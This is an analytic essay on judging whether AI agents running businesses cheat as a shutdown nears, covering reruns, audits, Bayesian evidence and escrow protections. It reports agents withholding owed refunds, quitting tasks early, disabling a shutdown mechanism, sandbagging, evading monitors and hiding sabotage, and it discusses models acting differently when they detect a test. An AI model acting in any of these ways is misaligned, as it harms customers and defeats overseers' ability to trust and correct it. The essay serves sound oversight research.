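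*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so twelve disks need 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. The study separated failures where a model gave up and claimed to lack room from those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

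| Model | Share of failures due to giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4 Mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Most of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures therefore came from stopping too soon, while almost all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's came from getting the puzzle wrong. Someone who saw only that the models had failed could not have told these two causes apart.

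Models overestimated the tokens involved by about 24% when they complained about lack of room, and underestimated them by 19% when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimates lead models to give up, but they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so giving up might also have influenced the estimate. Further training on successful solutions without such complaints reduced the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that much of it was habit rather than inability.

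Newer models differ in how they respond to a nearly full context window. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models replace earlier parts of their record with a summary so that they could continue. When warned that space was running out, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly finished with an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly wrote a summary and carried on.

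Instructions also made a large difference. The researchers had told the models to consider summarizing only once the window was 85% full, and Opus almost never summarized under that instruction. Without it, Opus summarized regularly, and it typically started when a 128,000-token window was only 16% full. The instruction may therefore have contributed to Opus's early finishes, along with the approaching limit.

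With the same window and no such instruction, Kimi K3 typically began to summarize when the window was 29% full, far from any end. Its developers had penalized overly long work during training, and Devoto and colleagues suggest this may have taught it to save space even when it has plenty. If so, the habit would be more like a lasting difference between agents than a response to a coming end.

### Shops run by AI agents

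AI-run shops are more like the organizations at issue here, because they have customers and suppliers who can lose money. Andon Labs developed Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which lasts one simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The model's score is the money it has at the end of the year.

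An agent that knows the final date should wind down by no longer ordering drinks that would arrive too late to sell, since only money counts towards the score. It may also stop paying refunds it owes. Suppose a $5 refund keeps a customer who brings in $1 of profit a month. With ten months left, paying it earns the agent $5 overall, but in the last week it loses $5. An agent that pays such refunds in March and refuses them in December has probably responded to the end, while one that refuses them all year has not changed its behaviour.

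An agent's final balance does not show how it behaved near the end of a run. A chart from a talk by Petersson of Andon Labs (AI Engineer, 2026) shows Claude Opus 4.7 finishing the year with the most money and GPT-5.5 overtaking Claude Fable 5 late in the run. GPT-5.5 might have gained ground by selling stock without replacing it, by refusing refunds, or through ordinary good sales. Telling these apart would require the agent's orders and its messages to customers, sorted by date.

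Some simulated shops have faced an end caused by failure rather than a scheduled end date. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* quotes two older Google models whose businesses were close to collapse. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was hoping for a miracle but would keep tracking its stock and focus on selling large items. Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something to do. Falling sales caused the expected end, as in a decline-driven exit, and neither passage describes cheating a customer.

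AI agents have also run real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude ran a small shop, partly to test whether a model can work for days or weeks without human help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes seven vending machines in company offices, where AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers and took requests from customers. According to AI Engineer's report of a talk by Petersson, Andon Labs later gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, partly because models in simulations had begun to take into account that the business might not be real.

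An observer can learn from real shops how an agent treats people in an ordinary month, and needs that record to judge how it behaves in its last month. But none of the results described here comes from an AI-run organization that was actually shutting down. The results show that some models change their play when a game is about to end and that some hurry when space seems short. They don't show how an agent with unpaid suppliers and waiting customers would behave in its final weeks.

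## How an observer could judge an AI-run organization before shutdown

Suppose an investment company owns a business that sells spare parts for industrial pumps. Several copies of one language model run it, each with its own job, such as buying, research, maintenance or refunds. On day 0 the owner, who also operates the system, tells the copies that the business will close on day 90 and that they should leave as much cash as possible. By the last month, four things have got worse.

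| Activity | Usual level | Days 61 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of new designs | 20 a month | 0 |
| Machine services done on time | 95% | 60% |
| Complaints answered within two days | 90% | 55% |
| Valid refunds paid | 96% | 40% |

Customers make about 200 valid refund claims a month, averaging $100, so in the last month the business kept about $12,000 that it owed them. An AI system can gain by breaking an obligation, even though it can't keep the money for itself, in the sense that every unpaid refund raises the figure the operator told it to maximize.

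### When the system learned of the end

Observers often have to guess when a human owner first expected to close her business. A language model can respond only to its training and the text it receives, so an observer with complete logs could see when each copy first read about the closure.

Some copies may not have learned of the closure on day 0, when notice was given. The buying copy might have read an email from the landlord on day −20 about ending the lease. The refund copy might not have seen the notice until day 12, when another copy mentioned it in a shared file. In that case, if refunds began to slip on day 5, the refund copy cannot have been reacting to the notice, and the observer should look for another cause. A copy can also lose track of the closure if it replaces its older records with a summary that omits it.

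All this depends on someone keeping the records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate alarming acts by AI systems, lists the full message history and snapshots of the system's files as the minimum. Even these may not be enough to reproduce an incident exactly, because the system may have interacted with outside services that have since changed.

### Trouble before the notice

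The observer next checks whether each decline began before the closure notice. Suppose the business answered 84%, 78% and 72% of complaints on time in the three months before the notice. If it had kept losing 6 points a month, it would have reached 54% in the last month, almost exactly the actual figure. The closure therefore explains little or none of the decline in complaint handling. Refunds, however, stayed at 96% until the notice.

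The operator's reason for closing matters too. If the building's lease ran out, the closure had nothing to do with the system's conduct. If slow answers had driven customers away, the decline in service caused the exit. The hardest case to interpret is a closure the operator ordered because it already suspected the system of keeping refunds. The observer would probably find misconduct in the final months, but it would have led to the closure instead of resulting from it. In a sample of such closures, late misconduct would be common even if no system had ever reacted to a closing date.

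Some systems neglect refunds even when no shutdown is expected. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business in which models compete. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it would save money by leaving refund emails unanswered, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so. If a system like that ran the parts business, its unpaid refunds in the last month would breach its obligations but would not be a horizon effect.

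### Suppliers that stay open

Suppose the same model runs five similar suppliers that are staying open, and their refund rate fell from 96% to 90% over the same three months because a payment company changed its rules. The closing supplier's rate fell by 56 points, so the rule change leaves about 50 points unexplained.

It helps if some of the comparison suppliers use the same model as the closing business. If the model's developer released an update on day 10 that made the model stricter about refunds, every supplier using it would change at about the same time. An observer who compared the closing business only with suppliers that used other models, or only with its own past, could mistake the update's effect for a reaction to the closure.

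### A plan to measure against

These comparisons show how far behaviour changed, but someone still has to say what the system should have done. It's easier to settle this before the results are in. By day 3, the operator could approve a written plan such as this:

- Research stops on day 5.
- The company's own machines get no routine service after day 70, and leased machines get full service until they go back.
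- The system answers complaints within two days until the end.
- The system pays every valid refund, and takes no payment for parts that it cannot deliver by day 85.

The observer then counts departures from the plan, which include the unpaid refunds and any missed service on a leased machine, but not the end of research.

A plan also makes honest changes easier to recognize. If the refund copy writes to the operator on day 40 that the payment service has failed and asks what to do, it has disclosed its departure from the plan, which is very different from an auditor finding a shortfall in June.

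The operator receives the leftover cash, so it might approve a plan that favors itself, such as one that pays no refunds after day 60. Someone representing the customers and creditors should therefore see the parts of the plan that affect them. If the system drafts the plan, the operator also needs to check it for gaps that benefit the system.

### Sorting the changes

The observer can now check whether an expense would pay for itself before shutdown and who would pay if the business skipped it. Suppose a machine service costs $300. With 20 days left, it would prevent breakdowns costing the business $100 on average, so skipping it saves the business $200. If the machine is leased, skipping the service also leaves the lessor with $500 of wear to repair.

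| Change | Would it pay back in time? | Who bears the cost? | Provisional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ended | No | The owner, who agreed | Wind-down |
| Service skipped on owned machines | No | The owner, who agreed | Wind-down |
| Service skipped on leased machines | Not for the business | The lessor, who did not agree | Possible opportunism |
| Complaints answered late | Does not apply | Customers | Mostly earlier decline |
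| Refunds unpaid | Does not apply | Customers, who did not agree | Possible opportunism |

These interpretations are provisional because none of these facts shows why the refund copy stopped paying. It may have kept the money because the organization was closing, or the payment service may have broken down in the same month.

### Running the last ninety days again

An observer of an AI-run business can approximate an experiment that nobody can run on people. She restores the system's files to their state just before day 0 and starts 200 copies of the whole system. A random 100 receive the closing notice, and the other 100 receive a message of the same length about something routine, such as a new postal address. Simulated customers then send all 200 copies the same complaints and refund claims for ninety days.

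Suppose copies with the notice pay 50% of valid refunds in the last month and copies without it pay 90%, so the estimated horizon effect is a fall of 40 points. With 100 runs in each group, if single runs typically differ from their group's average by 20 points, the standard error is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or about 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 34 to 46. The 90% estimates how the copies with the notice would have behaved on average without it. Studies of people can't observe the equivalent average, which is how leavers would have performed in the same months if they hadn't expected to leave.

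Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an AI agent's behaviour on something in its history should have evidence of this kind. An observer who only reads the log can see that the notice came before the unpaid refunds, but not whether it caused them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a restored system can differ from the original without anyone noticing. They tested a fixed program whose tools sometimes failed at random, saving it at 24 points and restarting it from each. Copies restarted from the same point always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tools failed rarely, and at 20 when they failed more often. The saved files had left out the program's place in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. With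 that restored too, copies from all 24 points matched the original run. The test did not use a language model, so it does not show how much such errors would change a model's behavior.

The observer should check that copies with the original notice behave roughly as the real business did. The real business paid 40% of refunds. The copies averaged 50% and typically varied by 20 points, so the real result is unremarkable. If they had averaged 95%, the rerun would be missing something that affected the real business, perhaps a payment fault.

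Chance also affects any single rerun. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each altered run with a placebo run, where the agent's original action is reinserted at the same step and the agent continues afresh. In a system with several parts, the observer also needs to know which part reacted. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) continues one frozen history in three versions: with the system intact, with one part altered, and with that part restored. At the parts business, the observer could give the notice to the refund copy alone, or to every copy except that one.

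### Changing more than the date

The observer can also vary other conditions at random. For example, she could repeat the experiment with another 200 copies and tell them all that an auditor will check every refund.

| Share of valid refunds paid | No end in sight | Closing on day 90 | Effect of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 90% | 50% | −40 |
| Audit | 95% | 92% | −3 |

A system that was too busy closing the business to process refunds should fall behind with or without an audit. In this invented result, the audit removes nearly all the effect, as one would expect from opportunism. But the copies may have inferred from the audit that refunds still mattered, so the observer should also try a plain instruction that refunds remain payable until day 90. If that works as well as the audit, the original notice may have been unclear.

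Unclear instructions have misled investigators before. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute varied conditions in this way, randomly setting 12 features of simulated workplaces across 628,653 runs with 23 models. They measured how each feature changed the rate of acts that people would disapprove of. Giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's wishes, raised the rate in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Threats of replacement or restriction had less consistent effects. A threat that a model might avert differs from a fixed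 closing date, but the result is a reason not to assume that every system reacts to shutdown in the same way.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against judging a change only by its effect on a simulation chosen for its bad result. Suppose the observer's first simulation produces no unpaid refunds, so she adjusts the details until it does, then removes the closing date. Refunds will probably recover somewhat whatever the date's effect, because she picked an unusually bad combination of details and almost any change would improve it. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested their adjustments on random combinations of features, not just on the one most likely to cause trouble.

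### Whether the system knew

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act a mistake if the AI system did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly went against what the user intended. The distinction matters because a clearer instruction or a simple block on certain actions can fix a copy that is confused about refunds, but a copy that means to keep the money may find a way around both.

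AI systems make mistakes that look much like misconduct. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent assumed its stock had arrived once the expected delivery date came, although the goods could arrive later that day. It then sent a helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported errors because the items were not there. One message from the simulations describes the business account as terminated and reports withdrawals from it as a financial crime. Similarly, a copy of an AI that handles refunds might stop issuing them because it wrongly believes the business has already closed, without seeking any gain.

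*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates lying from not knowing. It covers 112 customer-service cases, and the customer is owed something in 64 of them. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to under the policy and their record. It then gets a business reason to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie. A false denial counts as a lie only if the model answered the earlier question correctly. Some of the 18 models rarely made false claims under that pressure, while others made them in several kinds of business.

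The observer could ask copies of the refund system whether each of the 120 unpaid claims was valid. If they say that 115 were, ignorance of the rules explains few of the refusals. The copy that handled the claims could still have known the rules and believed that the payments had gone through.

To test whether copies that withhold refunds try to hide it, she could also let each copy choose whether an auditor sees the full accounts or only the research files. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar test of the model Kimi K2 Thinking, which sidestepped a tedious programming check in 13% of runs, against its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests it was avoiding work. But it never chose a narrow review that would have missed what it had done. The essay treats this as weak evidence of innocence, because the model may have recognized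 the test or misunderstood the choice.

Since nobody can check the true reason for a model's act, *Model Incrimination* asks for several independent experiments that point the same way. Even then, researchers can disagree. *Why did my model do that?* concerns R1 and o3, two models that deliberately did badly on a test. One analysis attributed this almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A critic rejected that explanation for o3, citing more detailed experiments on whether its behaviour depended on the consequences.

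### How far each finding should move the estimate

An observer can combine findings with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the system was opportunistic, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system was not. Suppose the observer starts with a 10% probability of opportunism, or odds of 1 to 9. The chances in this table are invented for illustration, and each row starts from 10% rather than from the result of the row above.

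| Finding | Chance if opportunistic | Chance otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ended | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Complaints answered late | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Refunds unpaid and listed as overdue | 30% | 15% | 2 | 18% |
| Refunds unpaid but recorded as paid | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |

Stopping research barely changes the estimated probability of cheating, because nearly every closing business does so, honest or not. Finding unpaid refunds that the system recorded as paid raises the probability from 10% to 69%, because honest systems seldom produce such records.

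The 69% depends heavily on the 2% chance of false records at an honest business. If payment services often report success when a transfer has failed, that chance might be 10%, which would reduce the likelihood ratio to 4 and the probability to 31%. The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1%, even a ratio of 20 raises the probability to only 17%.

The observer also can't multiply all the ratios together as if the findings were unrelated. Customers who don't get their refunds will complain, and their complaints will lengthen the queue. Once she has counted the missing refunds as evidence, she learns almost nothing new from late answers to those complaints.

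### When copies recognize a test

The copies in a rerun may notice that their customers are simulated. If the closing date would normally lower refunds by 40 points, but 60% of the copies recognize the test and pay refunds as usual, the measured fall will be only 16 points. The test can also overstate the fall. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work on Gemini models that realized which bad act a test was designed to detect and then chose to commit it.

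Random assignment does not fully solve this problem, because the closing notice may make a copy suspect it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that conflicts and threats made Claude 4.5 models somewhat more likely to mention being tested, at most doubling the odds. A difference between copies with and without the notice could then come partly from that suspicion rather than from the coming shutdown.

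The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. In a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. A 2026 study of openly available models found small effects at most.

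The observer also can't just discard the runs in which a copy mentions a test, since many copies may notice and say nothing. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time, yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect silent recognition from a model's internal activity, but none of their methods was reliable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because it mentioned being tested so often.

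An operator with many businesses could avoid simulation by randomizing the notice. If it had to close 40 AI-run shops on the same day, it could give 20 randomly chosen shops ninety days' notice and the other 20 thirty days' notice. For the sixty days in between, it could compare shops that had received notice with shops that had not, all while they served real customers. AI-run shops are still far too rare for an operator to run this experiment.

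### When the written reasoning is clean

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an observer can search it for a sentence such as "nobody will chase this refund after we close." Finding one is strong evidence of last-period cheating. The more often cheating models write such sentences, the more their absence counts as evidence against cheating.

Suppose the false payment records have raised the observer's probability of cheating to 69%, and she then finds nothing incriminating in the model's reasoning. Suppose also that an honest model never writes anything incriminating. If a cheating model would do so 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 and the probability falls to 31%. If it would do so only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.7 and the probability is still 61%.

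Recent models may be closer to the second case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes hide sabotage.

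These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show Astra's abilities more than its tendencies. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An observer therefore has some reason to be less suspicious of Astra at the start, but less reason to be reassured by reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need to do more than read the model's reasoning.

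### Two hundred copies of one system

Running one system two hundred times on one case can measure its reaction to that case quite precisely, but the runs are not independent cases. If the model misreads one clause of the refund policy, every copy may misread it the same way.

Suppose the observer wants to know how this model reacts to closures in general, and the true effect typically varies by 20 points from one kind of business to another. After 200 runs at the parts supplier, her estimate for a typical business is still uncertain by about 20 points, and two million runs there would not help. If she studied 16 different businesses, the uncertainty would fall to about 20/√16, or 5 points. Järviniemi and colleagues had more than 600,000 runs but only 11 environments, some of them versions of the same scenario, and they say the shortage of truly different environments is a major limit on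 the strength of their evidence.

### False accusations and missed cheating

Suppose 100 AI-run businesses close and 10 of them cheat. An investigation that catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 8 businesses that cheated and 9 that didn't. An operator that treated every flag as proof of cheating would be wrong about 9 of the 17 flagged businesses.

A false accusation can lead an operator to scrap a good system, and it damages the reputation of the model's developer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that sensational claims about AI behaviour also make later, true ones less credible. Missing real cheating can do harm too, because the same model may be running dozens of other businesses and could cheat again when they close.

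How sure the observer needs to be depends on what she wants to do. An action is worth taking if the probability of opportunism, multiplied by the loss the action would prevent, exceeds its cost. If an audit of the refunds costs $1,000 and would recover $12,000 from a cheating system, it is worthwhile at any probability above about 8%, so the operator should order it even at the starting estimate of 10%. If replacing the model at every other supplier costs $900,000 and would prevent $1 million in losses, the operator should be more than 90% sure, so 69% is not enough. At 69%, it could still put a person in charge of refunds at the next supplier to close.

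### Protections that do not depend on motive

Customers need their refunds whether greed, a misread policy or a broken payment service held them up. On day 0, the operator could put $80,000, enough for four months of valid claims at the usual rate, into an account that the AI system cannot access. An independent claims handler would use the order records to pay refunds from this account, so the system would gain nothing by withholding them. A month after the closure, the handler would return any remaining money.

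Similar arrangements protect the others who could lose. A bank can hold customers' payments until the parts arrive. The lessor can inspect its machines on day 60, while there is still time to service them, and again when they come back. An independent person can approve any sale of equipment outside ordinary business and check the price, which prevents losses that insolvency law's look-back rules can only be used to try to recover afterwards.

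These protections have drawbacks. A business short of cash may not have $80,000 to set aside, and if it can't pay everyone, reserving money for customers leaves less for its suppliers. Approvals also slow honest sales in the weeks when the business most needs to sell.

They also don't show whether the operator should trust the same model with its next business. To find that out later, the operator has to keep the logs, the files and access to the exact version of the model after day 90, because an investigator would need them for a rerun and the shutdown would otherwise remove them.
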